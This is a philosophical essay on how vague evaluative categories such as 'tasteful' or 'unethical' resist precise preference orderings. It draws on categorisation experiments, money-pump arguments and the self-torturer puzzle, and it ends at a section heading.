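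Stich thinks psychology casts doubt on the idea that people use definitions to categorize things. People consistently rate apples as more typical fruits than lemons, followed by coconuts and then olives. They are also quicker to classify typical examples. If people used a definition, all fruits would meet it equally, and it is unclear why typicality would affect their speed. However, in 1983 the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples of odd numbers than others, although "odd" has no borderline cases. Typicality alone therefore does not show that a category has borderline cases.

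Disagreement and changes of mind are better evidence. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged to the category. The students answered the same questions again about a month later, and another 24 students rated how typical each item was. The first group agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them. When asked whether a parachute is a vehicle, 52% said yes, 48% said no, and 30% gave a different answer the second time.

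Across all the pairs, 17% of answers differed from the majority's and 12% changed between the sessions. Verheyen, White and Égré give these figures in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, along with 19% and 10% from a 2006 replication. Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" follows a curve that rises with typicality. Some items departed from the curve, partly because they were unfamiliar or because people associated them with the category for some other reason. The general pattern is what one would expect if people say "yes" when an item is similar enough to a typical member, with a threshold that varies from person to person and day to day.

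Inconsistency can come from differing criteria as well as from a variable threshold. Two people may disagree about whether hiking is a sport because they require different amounts of exertion. They may also disagree about chess because one thinks a sport has to be competitive and the other thinks it has to be tiring. To find out whether the same person switches between such criteria, Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 psychology students in Belgium 132 questions about six categories, and repeated the questions about a month later. Three of the categories were fish, sports and tools. The other three were based on goals: things to rescue from a burning house, means of transport between Brussels and London, and weapons for hunting.

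The students changed 16% of their answers about the ordinary categories and 19% of their answers about the goal-based ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only eight items had no changed answers, among them goldfish, tennis and hammers. On the list for the burning house, the only such item was people.

The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the students by the criterion that best explained their answers. For at least one of the six categories, 73% of the students fell into a different group the second time. This probably overstates how often people switch criteria in general, because the researchers had picked categories in which earlier work had found two competing criteria, and most of the items were borderline. Still, such switching makes it harder to define a category precisely, because one has to choose a scale as well as a threshold on it.

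The category of things to rescue from a burning house is also the closest of these to a preference, since it is about what is worth saving. A person who says in March that she would rescue the photograph albums and in April that she wouldn't may have changed her mind about what she values. The experiment can't distinguish this from a change in how she understands the category, and there may be no clean way to do so for preferences stated in categories.

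People could try to handle borderline cases by giving them their own category. The sleeper could sort her nights into clearly restful, clearly not restful and unclear, and then rank the three groups. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) tested whether people can make this kind of division reliably. They gave 32 students in London 150 statements, 50 each about categories, general knowledge and the students' own lives. Half the students could answer only "true" or "false". The others also had a middle option, to use whenever they were not 100% sure. Everyone took the test again a week later.

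For general knowledge, the middle option helped. Consistency was 82% with two options and 90% with three, as one would expect if people know which facts they don't know. For categories it made no difference, at 82% with two options and 81% with three. In this and other experiments, Hampton and colleagues also tested autobiographical statements, moral beliefs and personal preferences, and they found the improvement only for factual knowledge. They compare the task to that of a jury that must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors apply a higher standard, but they find it no easier to tell whether the evidence meets it. Likewise, the line between clearly restful and unclear is probably as unstable as the line between restful and not restful.

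Epistemic theorists can accept all these findings, because people who don't know where a sharp boundary is will disagree about cases near it. But this ignorance would be strange, since people don't recognise it as reliably as they recognise their ignorance of ordinary facts. The evidence for that difference is suggestive at most, because the experiment with the 150 statements had only 16 students in each condition.

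Fruit and furniture are very different from moral concepts such as justice, and Stich knew of no experiments on moral concepts when he wrote his essay. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports one on the concept "unethical". The researchers asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals, one at a time. Online raters had already scored the proposals, which the researchers divided into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them that it cures itching.

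For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at about a third. For the rest, it fell in steps after the 96th proposal and was about 4% for the last 72. The students who saw the share fall rejected ambiguous proposals more often at the end than at the beginning, but the other students did not. As clear cases of unethical research became rare, students began to count milder cases as unethical.

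The ethics board experiment was the last of seven. In the first five, participants judged whether each dot in a long series was blue, and they began to call some purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they told participants to be consistent and paid them for it. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common. Participants who judged faces likewise began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare.

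Levari and colleagues conclude that people's concepts expanded, but the student reviewers might instead have felt that a conscientious board should reject a certain share of proposals. The warnings and payments make this explanation less likely for the dots, but the researchers did not use them with the ethics board. Either way, the students became more likely to reject the same sort of proposal because of what they had read before it. Levari and colleagues add that such shifts are sometimes reasonable. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer who finds little violence should not start to count jaywalking as assault.

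A fixed ranking of worlds does not allow this kind of shift. Suppose a reviewer wants above all to prevent unethical research. At ten in the morning she may prefer the world in which the board approves the itching study, and at noon the world in which the board rejects it, although she has learned nothing new about the study. She could call one of these preferences a mistake, but to say which, she would need a standard for "unethical" that is more stable than her own use of the word.

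### Whether precise terms could replace categories

A being with unlimited memory could rank worlds one by one, and it might be able to replace "restful" or "kind" with an exact, enormously long description. If so, people need categories only because their minds are limited. Some philosophers think evaluative categories would be indispensable even without those limits, because the things each one covers have nothing in common that can be described in other terms.

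Both sides usually accept a principle that Stich teaches. If two cases are alike in every respect that one can describe without moral words, they must also be alike morally. Philosophers say that a case's moral features "supervene" on its other features. So someone could in principle list every possible act that is kind, describing each in full without using "kind" or any other evaluative word, though the list might be infinite. The two sides disagree about whether the acts on the list share anything apart from being kind.

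In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell argued that the things an evaluative category covers need not share any feature that can be described in non-evaluative terms. He was opposing philosophers who divide an evaluative concept into a neutral description and an attitude. On their view, "cruel" might mean that an act causes a certain sort of suffering, with disapproval added. An outsider who neither shared nor understood the disapproval could then learn which acts are cruel by mastering the description. McDowell doubted that this is generally possible. Being kind can mean telling someone the truth, keeping quiet, offering help or leaving her alone. An outsider who had memorised a thousand examples, but had no idea why anyone admires kindness, might not be able to tell whether a new act was kind. Philosophers now express this idea by calling evaluative categories "shapeless"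 in non-evaluative terms.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Their argument starts from how people learn, and runs roughly as follows:

- People learn a word like "kind" from a limited number of examples.
- They go on to apply it to new cases, and they agree with one another often enough to communicate.
- They could not do this unless the new cases resembled the old ones in some way that they can detect.
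- Because the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, any such resemblance must have a basis in features that one can describe without evaluative words.

They conclude that the non-evaluative features have a pattern, even if nobody can say what it is. Without a pattern, learning the word would be like memorising a random list, and nobody can work out how a random list continues.

A defender of McDowell can accept that learners follow a pattern but say that only people who care about the things kindness responds to can see it. What the cases have in common is that they are kind. Sotala quotes a passage from research on emotion that describes something similar. The death of a parent and the birth of a child can both make someone sad if she sees each as the loss of something she values. The two events don't need to share any physical features.

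This explains why the pattern is hard to find, but the pattern still exists. Seeing an event as a loss is a psychological process, and in principle one could describe how it works. Davis's essay gives the example of cyanide and hemlock, which are both poisons, though a chemist who had never encountered human beings would have no reason to group them together. The category "poison" has a very irregular boundary if substances are sorted by chemical structure, but a fairly compact one if they are sorted by their effects on the human body. Similarly, a description of kindness might have to mention what people want and fear, but it could do so as facts about people, without endorsing anything.

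Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore seem to be right that there is some pattern, but they don't show that anyone could write it down, since it may be about as complicated as the brains that follow it. McDowell also seems to be right that an outsider without some understanding of human concerns would have little chance of finding the pattern in a list of physical details. So evaluative categories can probably be replaced in principle, though no human is in a position to replace them.

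A shapeless category could still be sharp, though, and any sharp category can define a utility function, even if nobody could write it down. "Heap", by contrast, has a pattern that is simple to describe in terms of grains and how they lie, yet it has borderline cases. The argument from learning also gives a reason to expect vagueness. A limited number of examples will fit many slightly different patterns that classify typical cases the same way but unusual ones differently, and the learner may have no experience that rules out all but one.

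### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Even if a precise description of kindness exists, people don't use it to form their preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons, and that these reasons are largely about evaluative concepts. They call "preference" a thin concept, because it contains only the idea that one option is better than another. Thick concepts, such as beauty, humour and health, combine evaluation with description. If we know that a flat-hunter preferred one flat to another because she found it more tasteful, we can make a reasonable guess about what she would think of a third, which we couldn't do from her preference alone.

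Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of decisions. The flat-hunter evaluates each flat under several concepts, such as taste, comfort and cost. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and chooses. They don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since people make many decisions out of habit.

The model allows for gaps in the flat-hunter's preferences when she weighs the evaluations against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between democracy with a severe risk of poverty and material security without political freedom. A vague category creates a gap earlier. If it is unclear whether a flat is tasteful, the flat-hunter has trouble before she compares taste with anything else. She would have the same trouble if taste were all she cared about, so a better method for trading off values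 would not help her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the simpler approach of treating each evaluative concept as one input to a utility function, alongside floor area and rent, because evaluative judgments don't reduce to observable features. To judge whether a research paper is novel, one has to compare it with everything already known in the field. To judge whether an act is helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. These examples show that the judgments take a lot of work, but not that they are irreducible, because each calculation starts from ordinary facts about papers and people. This view is closer to that of Jackson, Pettit and Smith than to McDowell's.

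They also note that language models often use evaluative adjectives in appropriate contexts. The models learn from text in which people constantly evaluate things and explain why, so they are hardly outsiders in McDowell's sense. Their use of these adjectives is therefore not a clear counterexample to his view, even if they apply the words correctly without sharing the concerns behind them.

A ranking also leaves out why someone values a thing. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. In the simplest version of the proposed formula, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things she values. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to her and catching it 0, and vaccination cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected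 value rises from 70 to 90, so vaccination is worth 20 to her, although she doesn't value it in itself.

Someone else might give vaccination a value of 20 just because he likes being vaccinated. If both learn that this year's vaccine doesn't work, its value drops to 0 for Miriam but stays at 20 for him. Nobody could predict this difference from their earlier numbers alone. De Font-Reaulx argues that knowing how values depend on one another makes it possible to predict preferences a person has never shown. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because nearly everyone values health and a scorpion threatens it.

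De Font-Reaulx says that a utility function cannot represent the fact that Miriam values one thing because of another. That is true of utilities assigned to partial descriptions such as "vaccinated", but a ranking of complete worlds contains more information, because each world includes whether she gets flu. Miriam is indifferent between two worlds that differ only in whether she was vaccinated, whereas the man who likes being vaccinated prefers the one in which he was. Given both rankings and both people's beliefs, an observer could work out which of them values vaccination for its own sake. Nobody has such a ranking, so in practice people have to ask for reasons.

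Some differences between people would not show up even in a complete ranking of worlds. Suppose one flat-hunter wants a tasteful flat as such. Another has never thought about taste, but wants a certain combination of colours, proportions and fittings. If that combination is exactly what makes a flat tasteful in every possible world, both people rank all worlds the same way. The same utility function therefore represents them both, although only the first values the category.

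## How a vague category breaks a preference ordering

The flat-hunter who wants a tasteful flat as such had a utility function only because the example specified, for every possible world, whether her flat was tasteful. Nobody's sense of taste is that exact, so some flats will be borderline. Each comparison she makes between two flats can then look sensible, even though no utility function represents her preferences as a whole.

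### A row of flats

Thoma imagines a row of flats, numbered 0 to 100, that differ only in their fixtures. Flat 0 is clearly tacky and flat 100 is clearly tasteful, but each flat differs from the next by very little, perhaps a single door handle. A flat-hunter wants a tasteful flat and cares about no other difference between them. According to tolerance, one door handle never makes the difference between tacky and tasteful, so any two neighbouring flats are either both tasteful or both not, and she is indifferent between them. But she strictly prefers flat 100 to flat 0.

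These preferences violate transitivity. She is indifferent between flats 0 and 1, so flat 0 is at least as good as flat 1 for her. Flat 1 is at least as good as flat 2 for the same reason, so by transitivity flat 0 is at least as good as flat 2. Continuing this way, after 99 uses of transitivity, flat 0 is at least as good as flat 100, which contradicts her preference for flat 100.

No utility function fits these preferences either. Her indifference between neighbours requires *u*(0) = *u*(1) = … = *u*(100), and her strict preference requires *u*(100) > *u*(0). Very small differences between neighbours don't solve the problem. If flat 100 is one unit better than flat 0, the hundred steps between them must add up to one unit, so at least one step is worth a hundredth of a unit or more, and she isn't indifferent at that step.

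Only 101 of the 5,050 pairs of flats in the row produce the contradiction, and she has to change her answer to at least one of them. If she stops preferring flat 100 to flat 0, she no longer wants a tasteful flat. She could instead refuse to compare two borderline neighbours, such as 47 and 48, saying neither that she prefers one nor that she is indifferent. But if she is still indifferent between all the other neighbours, then flat 48 is as good as flat 100, flat 100 is better than flat 0, and flat 0 is as good as flat 47, so by transitivity she prefers 48 to 47 after all. She needs at least two such gaps, and since her preferences are then incomplete, there is still no utility function. She would also have to decide where her indifference ends, and experiments by Hampton and colleagues suggest that people are no better at separating clear cases from unclear ones than at drawing the original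 boundary.

The contradiction depends on tolerance, since a sharp boundary, say between flats 52 and 53, would give the flat-hunter a consistent ordering. Thoma grants that some theories of vagueness reject tolerance, but replies that those theories also explain why it is attractive and why nobody can detect the boundary. Contextualists, for example, think there is a sharp boundary, but that it shifts with context and never falls between the two cases being compared. So even if tolerance is false, a flat-hunter who compares flats 52 and 53 will find no reason to prefer either.

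### What the inconsistency costs

Suppose she lives in flat 100, and an estate agent offers her one cent to move to flat 99. She is indifferent between the two flats, so she takes the cent and moves. The agent then offers her a cent to move to flat 98, and so on down the row. After a hundred moves she has gained one euro and lives in flat 0, but she would much rather live in flat 100. If the difference is worth 100 euros to her, the agent can charge her that much to go back. She then has the flat she started with and 99 euros less, and the agent can repeat the process.

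This is a money pump. Thoma considers money pump arguments the most persuasive case for the axioms of expected utility, because they show that the agent does worse by her own standards.

A flat-hunter who knows what the agent is planning can protect herself by stopping at, say, flat 90. But then she turns down a cent for a move she claims makes no difference to her. She keeps her money by acting as if she preferred flat 90 to flat 89, so she no longer acts on all her original preferences.

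Some philosophers don't accept that a money pump shows irrationality. MacIntosh's *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) argues that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to act on them. Tenenbaum and Raffman grant that such preferences may be rational, but point out that people also have attitudes to the series of options as a whole. If someone would never pick the last option from the full list, it is hard to see how she could be right to reach it one step at a time.

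The same thing can happen without anyone trying to exploit it. Thoma notes that the row of flats mirrors Jonathan Aldred's 2007 example, the "tragedy of the disappearing commons", in which people want an ancient commons to be unspoilt. The villagers might allow one small change a year, such as a bench, a wider gate or a few parking spaces. Each change is useful and no single one turns an unspoilt commons into a spoilt one, so each time the villagers prefer making the change to leaving things as they are. Eventually the commons is clearly spoilt, and they would gladly give up all the changes to have the unspoilt commons back. Unlike the flat-hunter, they may be unable to go back, in which case they lose the unspoilt commons for good.

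### More than two grades

Thoma concedes that a desire with only two grades, tasteful and not tasteful, is artificial. Suppose instead that the flat-hunter has five grades, from very tacky to very tasteful, and that flats 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 are clear cases of the five in order. She now strictly prefers flat 25 to flat 0, flat 50 to flat 25, and so on. If she is still indifferent between neighbouring flats, the contradiction arises within any of these 25-step runs, instead of needing a much longer one. The estate agent can also make money from a shorter run, by paying her 25 cents to move from flat 100 to flat 75 and then charging her to move back.

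A utility function for five grades has to rise in at least four places, though each rise can be smaller. Adding grades makes the rises smaller and more frequent, but the problem disappears only when every door handle matters to her. She is then no longer indifferent between neighbours, and *u*(*n*) = *n* represents her preferences. But her desire is now a graded one for better fixtures, and it no longer depends on whether a flat counts as tasteful.

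The problem remains if the flat-hunter also cares about other things. Suppose each flat in the sequence is slightly tackier but also slightly sunnier than the one before. She may ignore the tiny difference in fixtures each time and choose the sunnier flat, until she has a clearly tacky flat and the extra light doesn't make up for it. She strictly prefers each flat to the one before, but she also strictly prefers the first to the last, so her preferences form a cycle.

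### The self-torturer

The best-known example of such a cycle comes from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994, first published in 1990). A man agrees to wear a portable medical device that applies electric current to his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off), where it starts, to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week, he can try out different settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to its previous position. He can then either stay at that setting or advance by one and receive $10,000. Once he advances, he may never go back.

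At any setting, he prefers the next one, because it feels the same and he will be $10,000 richer. If he acts on this preference every week, after a little over 19 years he has ten million dollars and is in terrible pain. He would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. So he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. A utility function would need *u*(0) < *u*(1) < … < *u*(1000) < *u*(0).

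Quinn thinks most people are like the self-torturer in some way, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes walking past a doughnut shop on the way to the train. One doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight, his health or his bank account, no matter how many he has already eaten.

Quinn supposed that, under the standard theory of rational choice, the man should advance every week. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that under the standard theory his preferences are irrational and he should reconsider them. But it is hard to see which preference he should change, since it seems reasonable both to take $10,000 for a change he can't feel and to refuse $10 million for a lifetime of agony.

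### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer can keep all these preferences and that the theory should change. On their account, he has two vague projects: to live a relatively pain-free life and to make enough money. A vague project comes with one requirement, that he take the means necessary to complete it, and this requirement applies to the whole period in which he pursues the project. It also comes with permissions to work on it at particular moments, even when he would prefer to do something else.

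Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of someone writing a book. One Sunday at about four o'clock she considers reading another newspaper article, but goes back to work. She would have finished the book even if she had read the article, so nothing required her to stop reading just then. But if she had kept reading on every such occasion, she would not have finished it. They conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even if no single action in it is, and call this "top-down irrationality".

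The self-torturer's wish for a pain-free life therefore permits him to stop. He can't use this permission at the very beginning, because he wouldn't make enough money. He doesn't have to stop at any particular setting, but he is irrational if he goes all the way to 1,000. He also doesn't need to plan when to stop, just as someone who browses the web before writing an important memo usually stops in time without having chosen the moment in advance.

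This account also fits a common intuition about single offers. Suppose a man with chronic back pain can earn $100,000 by having one injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't detect. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that he may accept, and arguably must, even if his pain is already as bad as the self-torturer's would be at a setting where he ought to have stopped. The self-torturer is different because he faces a series of such offers. The standard theory can't treat the two men differently, because they are choosing between the same combinations of pain and money.

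White criticizes Tenenbaum and Raffman for not explaining when the permissions apply. Suppose you are writing an article and learn that a nearby power plant is leaking radiation. You could leave and easily finish the article at home, so staying to type would be absurd, even though typing is part of a vague project. A natural rule would forbid staying by requiring you to choose an option that substantially advances one of your projects over one that makes no appreciable difference to any of them. But this rule would also require the self-torturer to take the money every week.

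White proposes that the self-torturer should advance only if the step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. To decide which plans are reasonable, White uses Erik Carlson's rule that the self-torturer should stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one. If he can't tell where that is, he should compare settings that are further apart, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he finds, for example, that 300 is better than every lower setting on this list but 350 is clearly worse than one of them, he should stop at 300. This seems like sound practical advice, but it works by ignoring the comparisons between neighbouring settings that created the cycle.

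### Whether the puzzle is only a sorites

Tenenbaum and Raffman considered and rejected the idea that the self-torturer is simply in a sorites series that runs from bearable to unbearable pain. They argued that at each step he is deciding whether a little more pain is worth $10,000, as well as looking for the point where the pain becomes unbearable.

Elson replies that comparisons can be vague too. He begins with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, before night falls in ten hours. In a precise version, a cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units of value to him. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and he loses 4 units because he misses an episode of his favourite television programme. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then work until nightfall, which gives him 200 − 60 = 140 units. If he watches for another half-hour,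 he won't have time to finish the cairn, even though it might seem that a single half-hour could never make that difference.

Even if "cairn" is vague, there is still a point at which watching more television leaves the shepherd without a cairn, but where that point lies is either unknowable or indeterminate. So utility theory never implied that he should watch television all day. It only seemed to because "one stone never makes the difference" is so plausible.

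Elson constructs a precise version of the self-torturer in the same way. Each setting adds 5 units of value from money, while the total disvalue of the pain grows by about a third. The turn from setting 9 to 10 adds a little over 4 units of pain, so it is worth making. The turn from 10 to 11 adds nearly 6, so the self-torturer should stop at 10. A real person's preferences are less exact, so for a range of settings it will be unclear whether the next turn is worth making. Elson argues that such a person should stop somewhere in this range. If they do, it is indeterminate whether they have done as well as possible, but if they stop anywhere else, they definitely haven't.

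In *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), Chappell uses averages to make a similar point. Suppose someone receives the same payment for each of a hundred equal increases in pain, and the total pain outweighs the total payment. Then, on average, each increase outweighs its payment. If the first few were worth accepting, perhaps because money matters more to someone who has little of it, then at least the hundredth was not. Chappell concludes that there is no real puzzle, and adds that people care about how much pain they have, not about whether a description such as "relatively pain-free" applies to them.

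The increases don't have to be equal. If each setting has a total value, and setting 1,000 has a lower value than setting 0, then the thousand changes in between add up to a negative number, so at least one of them is negative. But a person whose preferences form a cycle has no consistent set of values for the settings, so the arithmetic can't prove that his preferences are mistaken. It does show that he has to believe, oddly, that a harm outweighs a benefit even though no part of the harm outweighs the matching part of the benefit.

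Tenenbaum and Raffman could answer with their example of a smoker. Suppose every cigarette gives her the same pleasure and the same small, independent chance of cancer. If a lifetime of smoking isn't worth the risk, then by averaging no single cigarette is worth it either, so the standard theory seems to allow her only to smoke always or never. They think it can be rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit. Ruling this out is a real weakness of the standard theory, but it seems easier to accept than the alternative, because the smoker who quits can't point to any difference between the last cigarette she smoked and the next one. In the self-torturer's case, the intuition about single offers is also less reliable than it looks. If ten million dollars is too little for all thousand increases, then $10,000 is too little for an average one. The offer sounds generous because it is hard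 to imagine a thousandth of the difference between comfort and agony, every day for the rest of one's life.

The averaging argument is less satisfying for the row of flats. Each turn of the dial can plausibly make the self-torturer's life slightly worse, so the harm can be spread over many steps. But a flat-hunter who cares only about whether her flat is tasteful doesn't value being slightly closer to tasteful. For her, a single door handle must account for the whole difference in value between flat 0 and flat 100, and she has no idea why it should be that one. Elson's reply does apply to her, since the falsity of tolerance implies that some neighbouring flats fall on different sides, but it doesn't identify which ones.

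Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, argues that the puzzle is usually stated in a misleading way. In the usual version, the self-torturer makes a series of individually rational choices and ends up with something he likes less than his starting point. But if someone's preferences form a cycle, there may be an option he prefers wherever he stops. This need not be a problem, since he might be choosing among several excellent holidays.

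The self-torturer's problem is that he ends up with something terrible when he could have had something good. "Terrible" and "good" are appraisals that place an option in a category rather than compare it with another option. Andreou thinks instrumental rationality, which is about serving one's own ends, has to take account of these appraisals as well as preferences. On this view, vague categories can guide a choice even when the preferences derived from them can't. Even if the self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before, he has a reason to stop before his life is terrible. The flat-hunter can make sure she ends up in a clearly tasteful flat, even though comparing each flat with the next never gives her a reason to stop. The boundaries of "terrible" and "tasteful" are still vague, but neither of them needs to find the boundary if they stop well before the borderline cases.

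### Vagueness and the limits of perception

The self-torturer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, and this can break a preference ordering even if none of his desires is vague. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagined 401 cups ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

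Luce called preferences like these a semiorder. In the simplest form, every option has a number, and the person prefers *x* to *y* only if *u*(*x*) exceeds *u*(*y*) by more than a fixed threshold. If the flats had values from 0 to 100 and the threshold were 1.5, she would be indifferent between neighbouring flats but would prefer flat 2 to flat 0. Her strict preferences are still transitive, because if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, each by more than the threshold, then *x* beats *z* by more than twice the threshold. Only her indifference fails to be transitive, because she misses small differences in something that has a definite value for her.

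Voorhoeve and Binmore doubt that limits of perception can make all of the self-torturer's settings feel the same as their neighbours. In their version, the self-torturer is Alice, and she records how often each setting feels like "no discomfort", "mild pain", "great pain" and so on. Suppose that two settings feel the same if these frequencies are identical. If every setting felt the same as the next, then setting 1,000 would feel the same as setting 0, which contradicts the story. So the frequencies must change somewhere, even if Alice's powers of perception are limited. Similarly, a meter that shows only whole kilovolts can't measure small changes, but as the voltage slowly rises, some tiny increase will turn the display from 0 to 1.

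Voorhoeve and Binmore allow that two neighbouring settings might be indistinguishable when she compares them only with each other. For example, if she goes back and forth between settings 750 and 751, she might report "great pain" half the time at each. But if she reaches each of them directly from setting 0, she might report "great pain" 51% of the time at 750 and 49% at 751, and otherwise report "very great pain". Comparing only the two settings with each other would miss a difference that the full record shows.

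With such a record, her choice at setting 10 might be whether to accept $10,000 for an increase from 18% to 19% in the chance of slight discomfort at any given time. She can weigh that as she would any other risk. Tenenbaum and Raffman object to an earlier version of this argument on the grounds that she might care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe the setting on other occasions. But she will have to live with the device for years, so it would be strange if she didn't care about those occasions too.

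The puzzle can remain even if she can feel every step. Voorhoeve and Binmore explain this with a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein have studied. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people often decide only by the clear difference. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer treats scores one point apart as similar, and goes by intelligence when applicants differ clearly in both. She chooses the first applicant over the second, and the second over the third, because of their experience. But she chooses the third over the first because of intelligence. Tversky got people to make cyclic choices like these in experiments. The scores are exact and the employer can read them all, so neither vagueness nor poor perception explains her cycle. Voorhoeve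 and Binmore think that a rational person would revise such preferences once she saw where they led.

One can test whether vagueness or perception is responsible in a particular case by giving the person better information. If Luce's coffee drinker wants as little sugar as possible, a label with the exact amount on each cup is enough for her to rank all 401 cups. A label doesn't help the flat-hunter, because she can already see that the door handle is different but doesn't think it makes the flat tasteful.

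One can also ask her to compare two clearly different options in the same category. If flats 5 and 25 are both plainly tacky and she is indifferent between them, she cares about the category. Someone who cares about the fixtures themselves, but can't detect small differences, would prefer flat 25.

Another way to test whether vagueness is causing the problem is to replace the vague word with an exact one, as Elson does with the cairn. If the shepherd knows that he needs exactly 15 stones, his problem disappears, so vagueness was the cause. But if he also has poor eyesight and can't tell 14 stones from 15, he will still have trouble and will need a better way to count.

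Quinn's original example combines both sources, which is one reason people disagree about it. Elson notes that making the steps perceptible, as he does and as Tenenbaum and Raffman do, substantially weakens the original puzzle. If the self-torturer felt no worse after a turn of the dial, it would be hard to justify refusing the money, since pain is bad only because of how it feels.

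## Turning a vague category into a precise ordering

The flat-hunter can avoid the borderline flats if she can afford a clearly tasteful one. But if a borderline flat is much cheaper, she has to decide what its doubtful tastefulness is worth to her. She could use several rules, which give different answers even in a simple case.

Suppose that flats 0 to 40 are clearly not tasteful and flats 60 to 100 clearly are. The first tasteful flat could be any from 41 to 60, so there are twenty admissible boundaries. The renter would pay up to 100 euros a month more for a tasteful flat than for one that is not, and otherwise cares only about the rent. She is choosing between flat 50, which is borderline, and flat 70, which is clearly tasteful but costs 60 euros a month more.

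If the boundary is at flat 50 or below, both flats are tasteful, and flat 50 is better by the 60 euros she saves. If the boundary is higher, only flat 70 is tasteful, and it is better by 100 − 60 = 40 euros. Each result holds for ten of the twenty boundaries.

| Rule | Result | After a one-euro discount on flat 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp boundary at 50 or below | Flat 50 wins by 60 | Flat 50 wins by 61 |
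| Sharp boundary above 50 | Flat 70 wins by 40 | Flat 70 wins by 39 |
| Degrees of membership | Flat 50 wins by 10 | Flat 50 wins by 11 |
| Unknown boundary | Flat 50 wins by 10 on average | Flat 50 wins by 11 on average |
| Agreement among all boundaries | No ranking | No ranking |

### Choosing a sharp boundary

The simplest repair is to pick one of the twenty boundaries and always use it. Her preferences are then complete and transitive, and she still cares only about whether a flat is tasteful and what it costs. But her taste gives no reason to count flat 50, rather than flat 51, as the first tasteful flat, and this arbitrary choice determines whether flat 50 is 60 euros ahead or 40 euros behind.

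A sharp boundary also makes a single door handle worth 100 euros a month. Pummer calls it "hypersensitivity" when a slight difference of one sort makes a radical difference of another sort. Examples would be someone deserving hell instead of heaven because of one more mild obscenity, or a life being radically better because of one fewer stubbed toe. Pummer finds hypersensitivity deeply puzzling and considers it a serious drawback of any theory that implies it.

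Not every sharp cut-off has this problem. People gain the right to vote on their eighteenth birthday, but only because the law treats seventeen and eighteen differently, and that legal difference isn't slight. Pummer makes a similar point about cut-offs that depend on desires. If someone wants at least a hundred grains of sand, the hundredth grain matters because it turns a collection she doesn't want into one she does. So the objection doesn't apply to a flat-hunter who simply adopts "flat 50 or better" as her aim. It does apply to someone who thinks tasteful flats are much better regardless of what anyone wants, because then the door handle alone has to account for the extra value.

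Pummer developed the objection for an argument about populations, where nobody's desire sets the cut-off. The argument starts with ten billion people with excellent lives. At each step everyone's quality of life falls slightly, but enough people join the population to make the result better overall. It ends with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and this population is supposed to be better than the first.

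One way to resist is to say that the trade stops working at some level of wellbeing, so that no number of people just below that level would be better than a certain population at that level. But Pummer assumes that a radically larger population at the same level would be radically better than the original one. If everyone in the larger population became very slightly worse off, it would then be no better than the original at all. Pummer grants that some philosophers reject the assumption about larger populations.

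Saying that the location of the cut-off is indeterminate doesn't help. Pummer compares this to a hundred worlds that are exactly alike in every natural respect, although ninety-nine are very good and one isn't good at all. That would be just as implausible if it were indeterminate which world was the exception. Likewise, on each of the twenty boundaries, some door handle makes a flat tasteful. A supervaluationist must therefore accept that some handle is worth 100 euros a month, even though they can't say this of any particular handle.

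### Degrees and unknown boundaries

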